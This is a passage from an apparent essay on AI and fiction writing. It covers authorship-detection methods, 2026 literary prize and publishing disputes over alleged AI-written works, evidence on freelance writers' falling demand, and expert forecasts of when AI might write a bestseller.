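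Some researchers hope to learn more from typing patterns over a whole session than from any single pause. Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, argues that people slow down before difficult words when composing a text but type at a steadier pace when copying. The correlation between difficulty and delay is 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. These figures come from different groups of people doing different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Condrey works for Writerslogic, a company in this field.

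When Condrey tested a classifier on genuine essay sessions and several kinds of faked ones, its AUC was 0.83, meaning that it ranks a random genuine session as more likely to be real than a random faked one 83% of the time. That is far too unreliable for accusing a student of cheating. Condrey warns that the method may misclassify people who write in a second language, have a motor impairment or are under stress, and that dictation leaves no keystrokes. It would also misclassify a poet who composes on a walk and types the poem up at home. Someone who asks a model for an argument and then puts it into their own words would probably pass.

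Draft histories are easier to read than typing rhythms, and drafts have already served as evidence in a dispute over a prize. *IRIS* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor that sorts keystrokes into the processes in Flower and Hayes's model and highlights the passages a writer has revised most. Fourteen creative writers tried a first version, and eleven used a later one for a longer piece over several sessions. One writer found a forgotten choice between "foolishly" and "deeply". Another saw that a passage had changed direction completely.

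Even the writers had to interpret these records. They might have revised a sentence heavily because they struggled with it or because they enjoyed playing with it, and an untouched sentence might be perfect or neglected. Zhou and colleagues found that writers compared the record with what they already believed about their habits, and sometimes changed their minds. An outsider has no memory of the writing to compare it with. A model could also invent convincing earlier drafts for a finished story, so a draft history is more persuasive if someone other than the writer recorded it at the time.

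### What writers hand over

Researchers can also learn what writers regard as their own work by offering to do some of it for them. For *Fabula*, a Google DeepMind project, Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) built an app that turns an idea into a story plan, divides the plan into scenes and smaller "beats", and drafts the script. Writers can edit or regenerate any of these. The researchers interviewed 18 experts and held three-hour sessions with 25, one of whom did both. Most of the 42 worked in theatre, film, television or universities.

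Many of these writers were happy to use the app for early work such as first ideas, background notes, world-building, breaking an idea into scenes and getting past "a bad first draft". Several wanted its opinion of scripts they had already written. The writers were much less willing to let it write the final dialogue. One said they would use it at the very beginning and never again in production. Another wanted it "to help me write as opposed to writing it in my place".

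This division of labour reverses the one in the imitation experiments, where people planned the scenes and models wrote the sentences. It partly supports Chiang's view that writers work in sentences, but the writers also wanted control of the plot. In the version they tried, adding one character could make the app rewrite the whole structure. This frustrated them so much that the team added buttons for locking parts of the plan.

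Not everyone considered choosing among the app's suggestions to be writing. One television writer disliked the idea of becoming "just a sort of arbiter of what is good or bad". A playwright said that reviewing the app's many amateurish versions took longer than writing a scene from scratch.

The writers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is already old, and whether they would hand over their dialogue to a better model depends on why they wrote it themselves. They may hand it over if they wrote it because the app's was poor, but a better model won't change their minds if they wanted the words to be theirs. One playwright gave both reasons, saying that the app couldn't mimic an author's voice and "you wouldn't really want it to anyway". The team recruited people through personal contacts, and each writer used the app for less than 90 minutes, so the sessions are better evidence of what these writers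 value than of what they would do with a deadline and a smaller fee.

### A test with four conditions

An experiment could separate the quality of a text from the practice of writing by independently varying who decides what to write and who selects among the drafts and revises them. Each role would go to either a person or a model, which gives four conditions. The same model would write the raw drafts in all four, so that differences in drafting don't affect the result.

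Suppose a magazine wants 5,000-word stories for an issue about debt. In one condition, a novelist decides to write about a woman selling her late father's boat, then picks and revises the drafts herself. In a second, a model makes all of those decisions. In a third, the novelist chooses the story and a model picks and revises the drafts, and in a fourth they swap roles. Everyone has the same budget. The models can keep notes, because without a record of their decisions they might fail later for that reason alone. Editors score the finished stories without knowing who made which decisions.

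The editors then write back that the woman's brother is more interesting than she is and ask for the story from his side. They also ask why the story omits how much the father owed. Whoever made the original decisions has to respond. The scores below, out of 10, are invented to show one possible result.

| Who decides what to write | Who selects and revises | Finished story (invented) | After a new direction (invented) | Defence of a choice (invented) |
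|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 7.1 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Person | Model | 7.0 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Model | Person | 6.9 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Model | Model | 7.0 | 4.9 | 3.9 |

In these invented results, an editor who saw only the finished stories would have no reason to prefer the novelist to the model. After the request for a new direction, though, the novelist's story is 2.1 points better. The model working alone wrote a good story but couldn't carry on from it, perhaps because it can't tell which parts of the first version the brother's story still needs.

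Trying every combination of person and model on the two jobs shows where the model is weak. After the new direction, giving only the revising to a model lowers the score by 0.9 points, and giving it only the deciding lowers the score by 0.7. If these losses added up, the model would score 5.4 on its own. It scores 4.9, so in this example a person doing either job makes up for some of the model's weakness in the other. Real results could be quite different. If the bottom row matched the top one in every column, it would be hard to argue that models produce good text but can't do the work of writing it.

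The defence is the hardest part to score, because models are good at producing plausible reasons and some excellent writers are bad at it. Editors could check each reason against notes and drafts from before the question, and test whether it guides later choices. If the novelist says she left out the sum because the siblings disagree about it, she should object to a new draft in which the brother states it as a fact. A model that gives the same reason but accepts that draft has not applied the reason to the new draft.

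The second stage partly measures quality again, because the revised story is also a finished text. But it also tests whether the writer can respond when the first version turns out to be the wrong story. Editors pay for that ability when they commission a writer, and a single round of scoring doesn't test it. The experiment still couldn't show that a model wanted to write about debt, which would matter more to Chiang than to the magazine.

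It would also need more stories than a magazine is likely to commission. If scores within each condition have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, researchers need about 140 stories per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a real half-point difference between finished stories. About ten per condition would be enough to detect the 2.1-point gap after the new direction. A small trial could therefore detect the model's failure to respond to the editor but be far too small to show that the finished stories were equally good.

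## Prizes, publishers and AI-written books

Researchers running an experiment can choose who plans a story and who revises it. A prize jury receives only the finished text and, if somebody accuses the writer of using AI, any notes and drafts the writer kept. In 2026 several prizes and publishers had to use this kind of evidence to work out who had written a story or a novel.

### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

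The Commonwealth Foundation, an organisation of Commonwealth governments, runs an annual prize for unpublished short stories. Entry is free, and the judges don't see the writers' names. In 2026 the prize received 7,806 stories. Readers and judges cut these to a shortlist of 25, according to The Independent's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*, and then chose one winner for each of five regions.

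The literary magazine Granta published the five winning stories on its website on 12 May. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, about a man who tries and fails to kill his wife. The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize* reports that the judges called its language "sublime" and "precise yet richly evocative". Readers online soon pointed to sentence patterns they associated with chatbots.

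Someone then ran every winning story since 2012 through the AI-text detector Pangram without asking the writers. Kejera (2026) reports in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* that Pangram labelled Nazir's story and those of two other writers as at least partly AI-generated, and two of the five 2026 winners as fully human.

Nazir insisted the story was his own, according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). Sharon Aruparayil, another winner whose story Pangram had flagged, told The Independent that it had "only human hands and eyes on it". She asked how she was supposed to trust readers who couldn't trust themselves.

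Kejera objects that detectors are unreliable and biased against people who write non-standard English, which is a serious worry for a prize that seeks writers from across the Commonwealth. But Pangram had examined roughly 75 winning stories, five a year from every part of the Commonwealth and most of them written before ChatGPT, and flagged three. If it regularly mistook Caribbean or African English for AI writing, it would probably have flagged more. It could still have been wrong about any of the three, because a low error rate across many writers doesn't show how a detector handles one unusual writer.

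Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), responded in a statement that Granta's editors hadn't chosen the winners or the jury, but had shown Nazir's story to Anthropic's model Claude and asked whether AI had generated it. Claude's reply was that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". The reply also described a few passages, including a morning greeting and a paragraph about farming an acre of land, as too oddly specific for a model to have written unprompted, and suggested that these were the story's human core, if it had one.

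Models do well as detectors in tests on thousands of texts whose authorship the researchers know, but Granta asked one question about one story whose origin nobody at the magazine knew. Claude guessed from style that the story had a human core, crediting the unusual passages to a person and the smooth ones to a machine. Rausing allowed that the answer might reflect AI bias, wrote that "perhaps we never will know", and kept the stories online until the Foundation reached a conclusion.

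The Foundation at first relied on the writers' word. In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, published on 19 May, its director-general, Farook (2026), said that all the shortlisted writers had personally stated that they used no AI. The Foundation didn't use AI detectors because giving them unpublished fiction would raise problems of consent and ownership. Until a reliable method existed, the prize had to operate on "the principle of trust".

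The Foundation relied on trust alone for only a few days. By 22 May it was reviewing the available evidence, and on 22 June *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026) announced the results of a month-long investigation. The Foundation had talked in detail with all five winners about how they worked, examined their drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulted the judges. It was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories".

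Drafts are better evidence than a promise, but nobody outside the review can assess these. The statement doesn't describe their contents or name an outside examiner, and the judges had a reason to defend their choices. Still, the people who saw the drafts decided in the writers' favour, and the writers' accusers had only the finished stories.

The Foundation still refused to use detectors, again citing unpublished work. That reason applies to the 7,801 entries that didn't win, but it's a strange reason not to check the five winners, which anyone could read on Granta's website and which other people had already run through Pangram.

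Granta ended its partnership with the prize the same week (Somers, 2026, *Commonwealth Prize Review Concludes That "AI Was Not Used"*). The magazine said the 2026 selection had "caused a great deal of controversy", according to the Indian news site Scroll.in. On 30 June the Foundation named Nazir the overall winner (Scroll.in, 2026, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*). Louise Doughty, who chaired the judges, called his story original, poetic and deeply moving (Repeating Islands, 2026, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*). The Foundation has since postponed opening the next prize until January 2027 while it reviews the entry rules (The Guardian Nigeria, *Commonwealth Foundation delays entry for 2027 Short Story Prize*).

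The Caine Prize for African Writing had a similar dispute over its 2026 winner, the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza. Its organisers also held a review, found "no evidence" of generative AI use and confirmed the award (Brittle Paper, *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner After AI Review*, 2026). This finding is weaker than the Commonwealth Foundation's, and perhaps more realistic. Bartlett's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) describes the questions the case has raised about racial bias and about who gets to define human writing.

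### Two novels that publishers dropped

In March 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled the American edition of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, and stopped selling the British one. The New York Times reported that Hachette acted after the newspaper showed it evidence that AI had produced parts of the book. Ballard denied using AI herself and told the newspaper that an acquaintance she had hired to edit an earlier, self-published version had used it.

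If Ballard's account is right, a person made up the story and AI altered some of the sentences, perhaps a great many. A detector can't confirm or refute this, because it can't show who typed the prompt or what the text looked like before the changes.

The case of Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-born writer in Quebec, took longer and produced more evidence. His first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was Either That or Die"), follows someone who leaves gang-ridden Haiti and crosses several countries to reach Canada. Publishers in more than 20 countries bought it, and the Paris house Grasset reportedly paid 300,000 euros for the French rights, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations*.

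Pierre Assouline is a juror for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize. Five days after the novel came out in France, he called it a textbook case of the need to separate a book from the noise around it, in a post on his blog (Assouline, 2026, *Le choc Thélyson Orélien*). On 2 September the Académie Goncourt put it on the prize's first list of 16 novels. The prize is worth about ten euros, but it can add hundreds of thousands of copies to a book's sales (Murua, 2026, *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy*). On 21 September the novel won the Fnac bookshop chain's prize for fiction.

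An anonymous online account called "Balance ton Claude", roughly "Turn in your Claude", then raised the alarm. On 25 September the academy removed the novel from its list. It cited "several credible researchers and journalists" who thought AI had very probably produced most of the book, and said its role was to honour literature written by humans. Orélien denied using AI, called the campaign racially motivated and promised a file that would prove he had written the novel. Grasset said it had "absolute trust" in him.

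Hürriyet Daily News reported at the time that different detectors had given different results. A month later the academy's president, Philippe Claudel, defended the decision on French radio, saying that everything pointed the same way whichever detector was used, according to RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026). The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless the detectors all found some AI-generated text but disagreed about how much.

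Claudel also cited plagiarism. Journalists had found that a newspaper column Orélien wrote in 2013 was almost entirely a lightly edited translation of an article in The Philippine Star, and that a 2010 novella contained phrases from a 1960 French book. Orélien later admitted plagiarism. The plagiarism gave people a reason to doubt his word, which was most of the evidence he could offer, but it doesn't directly show how he wrote a novel years later.

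Orélien never delivered the file. On 14 October he told the news agency AFP that no machine had created a single sentence of the book. *Utilisation de l'IA* (Fragasso-Marquis, 2026) reports that his Canadian publisher, Boréal, admitted the same day that it had no proof. *Allégations d'IA* (Glorieux, 2026) reports that three days later Boréal confirmed that Orélien had stopped gathering evidence, though the publisher would have preferred a definite answer.

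Boréal then commissioned an outside analysis of the novel's working files, which found traces of AI tags in the metadata of some documents. On 21 October Boréal announced that it wouldn't reprint the novel or publish anything else by Orélien, though it wasn't recalling copies already on sale. According to Chauvin's *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (2026), the company said that he had repeatedly assured it he never used AI and that the files were inconsistent with this. RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026) reports that Orélien still maintained the next day that he had written the book.

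These tags are stronger evidence than a detector's score because they don't depend on how the prose sounds, but they are weaker evidence of who wrote it. A tag might mean that a model drafted a chapter, or that Orélien used an AI tool to correct the spelling in a finished one. According to Ndongo's *Les Éditions du Boréal rompent leurs liens avec Thélyson Orélien*, Boréal said it still didn't know how much he had used AI.

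Chauvin reports that Orélien submitted the novel on 12 September 2025 and couldn't produce any drafts from before that autumn. If so, the surviving files may cover little more than the revision of an already complete book, and they can't show whether a person worked out the story gradually or a model generated it.

### Romance novels by the hundred

Coral Hart, a romance writer, told The New York Times in February 2026 that she had used AI programs to produce more than 200 novels in the previous year. She published them herself on Amazon under 21 pen names. The books sold about 50,000 copies in total and earned her a six-figure sum. One program wrote a novel in about 45 minutes while she was talking to the reporter.

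Hart describes her method openly, although "Coral Hart" is one of her pen names. She still does several parts of the job. She chooses the kind of romance and the pen name, tells the program what story to write, and decides what to put on sale. She also judges which program suits which task. For example, she found Claude's prose the most elegant but thought it bad at flirtatious dialogue. She also runs the business, so she is responsible for dealing with customer complaints and changes to Amazon's rules.

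She no longer writes most of the sentences, and she probably gives each book much less attention than a novelist would. Two hundred novels a year is nearly four a week. A 60,000-word romance takes about four hours to read at an ordinary speed, so she could read all of them, but she couldn't revise each one the way a novelist would.

She sold an average of about 250 copies a title. That would be a failure for a novelist who spent six months on each book, but it provides a good income for someone who can make a book in a day. This is replacement through price and speed, which helps explain why other romance novelists fear for their incomes. Her sales are weaker evidence of whether readers would knowingly accept a machine's novel, since Hart told the newspaper that stigma kept her from telling them she used AI.

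Disclosing AI use doesn't have to end a writer's career. In *Quand un écrivain admet utiliser l'IA, en toute transparence*, Fortin-Gauthier, Volpato and Théroux (2026) profile the French author Sébastien Bailly, who admits using AI in his writing. They contrast his openness with Orélien's opacity and point out that anyone trying to denounce Bailly would be repeating what he has already said.

### What juries, editors and buyers noticed

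The readers in these cases were experienced. At least seven people read each Commonwealth winner. Editors at Hachette, Boréal and Grasset chose their novels. Orélien won the Fnac prize, and the Goncourt jury had listed him. Outsiders, not these institutions, raised the alarm about AI use.

In each disputed case, either the editors and jurors failed to notice machine prose, or they noticed it and liked it, or attentive readers mistook a person's style for a machine's. Some experienced readers were therefore wrong, but the text alone doesn't show which ones.

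However, the juries were choosing the best stories, not looking for AI, and a reader who isn't expecting AI text may attribute a strained simile to the writer's ambition. The judges may also have lacked practice, since people who reliably spot AI text tend to use language models for writing every day. A fair test would mix stories known to be AI-written into real entries and warn the judges. The 2026 disputes show what happens without a warning, which is how most juries and editors worked until recently.

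Expert praise also stopped counting for much once people doubted a text's origin. Nazir's judges didn't withdraw any of their praise. The text of Orélien's novel didn't change between 24 and 26 September, yet the academy dropped the book without claiming that it was badly written. In the academy's view, the prize honours a person's work as well as a good text, so quality alone was not enough.

The novel's sales, however, peaked after the accusations and reached nearly 65,000 copies in the six weeks to the end of September, according to RTL's *Si le livre est bon, on s'en fout comment il a été écrit* ("If the book is good, who cares how it was written", 2026). It was then the best-selling novel in France, ahead of the popular author Marc Levy, according to Chauvin's *Ce roman controversé exclu de la sélection du Goncourt* (2026).

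Blick's *Payot Lausanne vend toujours le livre de Thélyson Orélien* (2026) reports that two booksellers at the Payot bookshop in Lausanne kept recommending the novel because it had moved them deeply, even after a customer made a scene about it. For the customer, the origin of the words spoiled the book. Chiang's argument would lead us to expect both reactions.

The sales don't show that the French public is happy to read AI novels. Some people presumably bought the book out of curiosity about the scandal, some because they believed Orélien, and some because they had seen it in a window and hadn't heard the news. By mid-October Boréal reported that sales had slowed, but it gave no figures and had also run out of stock. A better test would offer the same novel at the same price under two honest descriptions and compare sales.

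### Why institutions asked for drafts

The Commonwealth Foundation and Boréal at first trusted their writers but later asked for files, once they had learned all they could from reading the work. A detector's score or an editor's hunch is an estimate based on style, and a writer who naturally writes in that style can only repeat that the work is theirs. Drafts give both sides other evidence to examine.

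They also move the burden of proof to the writer, and some honest writers won't be able to meet it. A person who types over the same file for two years has one draft, and a person who writes in notebooks may have thrown them out. Farook points out that many finalists are at the start of their careers, when few people think to keep their drafts as proof. A dishonest writer could have a model fake the drafts.

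Boréal called Orélien's case extraordinary and said it wouldn't act as an investigator of its authors, now or in the future. That is understandable for a company that depends on its authors' goodwill. But a publisher that refuses to investigate has to rely on a promise in a contract, and the promise may be ambiguous. A writer who let a model suggest a title, translate an interview or check the commas could sincerely sign a statement that they had written the book.

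A rule has to name the uses of AI it forbids. The Commonwealth Foundation found that AI wasn't used "to write" the stories, which leaves open whether anyone used it for research or spelling. The Goncourt academy's test, that humans should have written the book, has the same gap. Organisers who want to reward only the sentences could ban generated sentences and permit everything else. If they want to reward the whole practice of writing, they would also have to ask about AI use in planning and revision, and would need even more of the record to check the answers.

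### Scandals as a sample

Cases like these reach the newspapers because somebody became suspicious, so the coverage leaves out AI text that nobody suspects and dull AI-written stories that editors reject. Newspapers are also more likely to report on a famous prize than on a small magazine that quietly drops a contributor. Counting scandals therefore can't tell us what share of published books contain AI text or how often editors catch it.

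The accusers also choose whose work to check. The three prize disputes concern writers from Trinidad, Zimbabwe and Haiti. That could reflect a bias in the detectors or in the people using them, or it could be chance, since there are only three cases. To find out, researchers would have to run the same detector on the winners of many prizes in many countries, rather than on one prize's winners after a rumour, and publish all the results, including those that found no sign of AI.

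Even if a machine-written text were proven to have won a prize, we could infer little about how well models write without knowing how many such texts had competed. Suppose a model had written one of the five Commonwealth winners. That would be a very good result if models had written only ten of the 7,806 entries, but a poor one if they had written 5,000. Nobody knows how many they wrote, and the review concluded that they wrote none of the winners.

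A disputed novel is also weak evidence because we don't know which model the writer might have used, what the prompts contained, how many versions the writer rejected, or how much of the final text a person rewrote. We therefore can't judge models by the flaws critics find in *Shy Girl*, which a person may have written, or by the fact that readers wept over Orélien's novel. Hart's books are more informative because she says what the programs did and what she did. They show that a person directing a model can sell a large number of romances, with a few hundred copies sold of each.

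## Writers' jobs, and what forecasters expect

Disputes over prizes involve only a few writers, while many more earn their living from blog posts, product descriptions, press releases and other copy whose buyers seldom care who wrote it. Economists can track part of this work on freelance platforms such as Upwork, where clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them. A client who starts using a chatbot can stop posting jobs, so a fall in demand tends to show up there before it reaches official job statistics.

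### Freelance writing since ChatGPT

The earliest studies compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu compared job posts for work that software can easily take over, such as writing and coding, with posts for work that needs more manual effort. A weak economy should reduce both kinds of post, so the difference between them is an estimate of ChatGPT's effect. Posts for automatable work fell by 21% relative to the others, according to the summary in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that writing posts fell most, by 30%, compared with 21% for software and web development and 10% for engineering.

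Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied individual freelancers on Upwork and found much smaller effects. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers who sold writing services got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less. Among those who still got work, the number of jobs fell 4.7% and monthly income fell 5.1%, according to *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026).

A 30% fall in posts and a 5% fall in earnings can both be right, because freelancers with regular clients may keep working for them without a public post, and an average for existing freelancers leaves out people who would otherwise have joined the platform. Another early study found fewer newcomers in fields that depend on text.

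A later study by Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for writing and translation fell, with short jobs hit hardest. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) found that highly rated freelancers in exposed occupations lost as much as the rest, and possibly more, which suggests that quality didn't protect them. Perhaps clients have less reason to pay extra for an excellent writer when a model can write competently.

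The newest figures come from OpenAI and Upwork. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, sorted more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations by the kind of freelance work they resembled and compared them with job posts on Upwork. Content writing, which includes blog posts, marketing copy and product descriptions, made up 14.5% of the conversations but only 1.3% of the posts in the first half of 2026. For professional and business writing, the figures were 10.2% and 0.4%.

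Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. In the following year, content writing's share of all posts dropped by almost a third, from 1.84% to 1.27%, and professional and business writing lost about a fifth of its share. Some of the decline in share reflects growth in other categories, since mobile development alone gained 2.27 percentage points. The figures don't measure pay.

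Chin and colleagues present their comparison as descriptive, and heavy use of ChatGPT doesn't always coincide with falling demand. Customer service, for example, is common in ChatGPT conversations but gained share on Upwork. Both companies also have an interest in the conclusion they emphasise, that clients still need freelancers. The writing figures count against that conclusion, which makes them easier to believe.

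Clients now also hire people for projects that involve AI, and offer about 52% more for them than for other fixed-price projects in the same category and month. Between 2023 and 2025, AI-generated written content fell as a share of these projects while video production, social-media campaigns and marketing automation rose, so copywriters who want the better-paid work may have to learn to edit video.

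Companies' spending on freelancers also fell, although the data cover all freelance work, not just writing. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) analysed spending by firms that use Ramp, the corporate-card company where he works. In late 2021, these firms spent 0.66% of their budgets on freelance marketplaces. By the third quarter of 2025 the share was 0.14%, and more than half of the businesses that had used freelancers in 2022 had stopped, according to Ramp's *AI's first substitution*.

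That comparison starts a year before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't explain all of the fall. The same firms' spending on AI model providers rose from nothing to nearly 3% of their budgets, almost six times what the marketplaces lost, so most of the AI money must have come from elsewhere.

### What writers report

In the summer of 2025, Gotham Ghostwriters, a ghostwriting agency, and the author Josh Bernoff surveyed 1,481 working writers. Publishers Weekly's *New Report Examines Writers' Attitudes Toward AI* (2025) reports that nearly half of the freelancers said AI had already reduced demand for their work. About three in four freelancers and corporate writers expected their opportunities to decline. However, 21% of the most advanced AI users reported more demand.

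Writers often can't know why a client stopped sending them work, so some respondents may have blamed AI for an ordinary budget cut. But their answers fit the platform data, as does the pattern of AI use across jobs. About 73% of content-marketing writers used AI, compared with 44% of journalists and 33% of copy editors.

Freelancers who use AI can still feel threatened by it. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, four of the nine who worked in marketing and writing said that AI was replacing work, and three of those four used it themselves. *From Producing to Validating* argues that such workers can get trapped, because falling pay pushes them towards quick jobs and away from the slow learning that might make them harder to replace.

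There is less evidence about writers on a payroll. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies with conflicting results. One found a 13% relative fall in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Another found a similar fall among young Danish workers, but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI. These studies pool many occupations, so they don't show what happened to staff writers or editors.

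### Novelists' incomes

Between February and May 2025, the Cambridge researcher Clementine Collett surveyed 332 people in British fiction: 258 published novelists, 32 literary agents and 42 people who work in publishing. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, published that November, reports the novelists' expectations, with 51% saying that AI was likely to replace their work entirely and 85% that it would reduce their future income.

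Novelists' losses so far were smaller. Some 39%, or about 100 people, said that generative AI had reduced their income. That figure counts a novelist who lost one small commission the same as one who lost half a year's earnings. *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025) lists among the causes competition from AI-generated books and imitations that appear online under real authors' names. Many novelists had also lost copywriting or translation work that used to support their fiction.

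When Collett asked all 332 people which authors were most at risk, 66% called romance writers "extremely threatened", 61% said the same of thriller writers and 60% of crime writers. They thought literary fiction was the safest. About 90% of the novelists publish through traditional houses, so we can learn little from the survey about self-published romance writers, who compete most directly with people like Coral Hart.

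Translators seem to have lost work earlier than novelists. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 65% of fiction writers expected AI to reduce their income (European Writers' Council, *SoA Survey UK*, 2024). Most of the Australian writers and illustrators surveyed for *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* (Liang, Barrington and colleagues, 2025) also thought AI might displace their paid work.

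Writers' incomes were falling long before language models came into use. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, found in 2023 that the median full-time author earned $10,000 a year from books and $20,000 from all writing, about 42% less than in 2009. CREATe, a British research centre, reports a similar decline in surveys of UK authors that go back to 2006. The median British author earned only £7,000 in 2022, so many novelists support their fiction with commercial writing such as brochures. Economists measuring AI's effect on authors' incomes have to separate it from this earlier decline.

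AI has also increased the number of books competing for readers. In *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (NBER, 2026), the economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel estimated that monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in 2020–22 to more than 300,000 by late 2025. They measured quality mainly by how many reader ratings each book received, which is closer to popularity than to literary merit. By this measure, the average book got worse, and authors who started after ChatGPT's release wrote a disproportionate number of the weak ones. Authors who were already active wrote more than before and still produced much of the better work.

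In a typical category, the 200th-best book of the month was better than before, because tripling the number of releases makes it more likely that a few will be decent. The top 100 hadn't clearly changed. Readers gain a little from this, but a novelist in the middle of the list has more rivals. Amazon gained 6.7 million new e-books in 2023–25, compared with 3.6 million in the previous three years. If readers had bought no more new books in total, the average new book would have sold 46% fewer copies.

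### When researchers expect an AI bestseller

None of these losses required a machine to write an outstanding book. Most forecasts about AI writing, however, ask when one will.

The organisation AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about when AI will be able to do various tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey. One task is to write a novel or short story good enough to make The New York Times' bestseller list. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Each respondent gave dates for four of 39 tasks, so only about 250 of the 2,778 researchers answered the question about fiction.

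| Survey | Respondents | Date by which a bestseller has an even chance | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2046 | Median answer |
| 2022 | About 740 | 2032 | Median answer |
| 2023 | 2,778 | About 2030 | Curve fitted to each person's answers, then averaged |

The two medians come from Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and the 2023 date comes from AI Impacts. The last two rows use different methods, so the two-year gap between them understates how much researchers changed their minds. AI Impacts, using its own method for both years, found that the expected wait fell by more than half. If the 2023 respondents expected to wait about seven years, those in 2022 must have expected to wait more than 14, which puts their date in the later 2030s. Leaving out the most extreme answers gives a shift of about six years, with a plausible range of two to ten. Either way, the 2040s date comes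 from the 2016 survey, and much of the change happened before ChatGPT.

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' forecast date for a typical task moved about three years later, as they pushed back dates for tasks AI hadn't yet done. But the forecast date for AI writing a bestseller moved 14 years earlier, and only two mathematical tasks moved further.

These surveys have a poor record. In 2022, researchers predicted that AI would master poker in 2027, but it had already done so in 2019. They also expected five abilities to take between four and ten years, and ChatGPT demonstrated them three months later. So the bestseller date is a better guide to how researchers' expectations changed than to when the book will arrive. When their recent forecasts have been wrong, they have mostly been too late.

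Another result from 2023 bears on whether writing a book amounts to doing a writer's job. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked others about every occupation, the even chance came by 2116. The gap surprised Grace and colleagues, because an occupation seems to be made of tasks, and they suspect that much of it comes from the wording. But some respondents may have thought that doing a job involves more than completing a list of tasks.

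### Pulitzer-worthy novels by 2030

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly asks the same people for forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe its 339 experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In the first survey, the experts read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" one, models write respectable short stories, but people have to heavily rewrite their novels to fix plot holes and inconsistent style. In the "rapid" one, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer.

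The experts predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress in general. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute announced this as the chance of that scenario, which the experts had not been asked to estimate.

Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a share of votes isn't a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. An expert who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" should answer 23%, but would give that scenario almost no chance of being the majority's choice. Another expert might answer 23% because they see roughly a one-in-four chance that nearly everyone will choose it.

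Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that when nobody can settle a question directly, forecasters often score it by a panel's later verdict. But the institute changed its wording in December 2025. It now says the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say AI most closely matches a rapid scenario that fits some of these claims.

Because the wording includes "some of", a panelist's choice in 2030 may not reflect their view of AI fiction. One might choose "rapid" because of software and medicine while finding the fiction dull, and another might admire the fiction but choose "moderate" because cancer is still common. So the 23% is a poor estimate of the chance of a Pulitzer-worthy novel, even with the new wording. Bouchard also complained that the panel had no option below "slow", which could push answers upwards. Murphy replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario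 had already arrived.

Karger and colleagues used similar scenarios but asked for probabilities. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, models can write books as good as the 2025 Pulitzer winners and negotiate the contracts for them. The study asked what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, not whether anyone would use it. It also found that experts disagree less about how capable AI will be than about how capable AI will affect the economy, so even a correct forecast that AI will write a prize-worthy novel would leave much uncertain about novelists' jobs.

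In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that the panel's experts expected AI to matter more by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. Their average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, moved from 7.50 to 7.89. The published highlights don't include a new figure for the 2030 scenarios.

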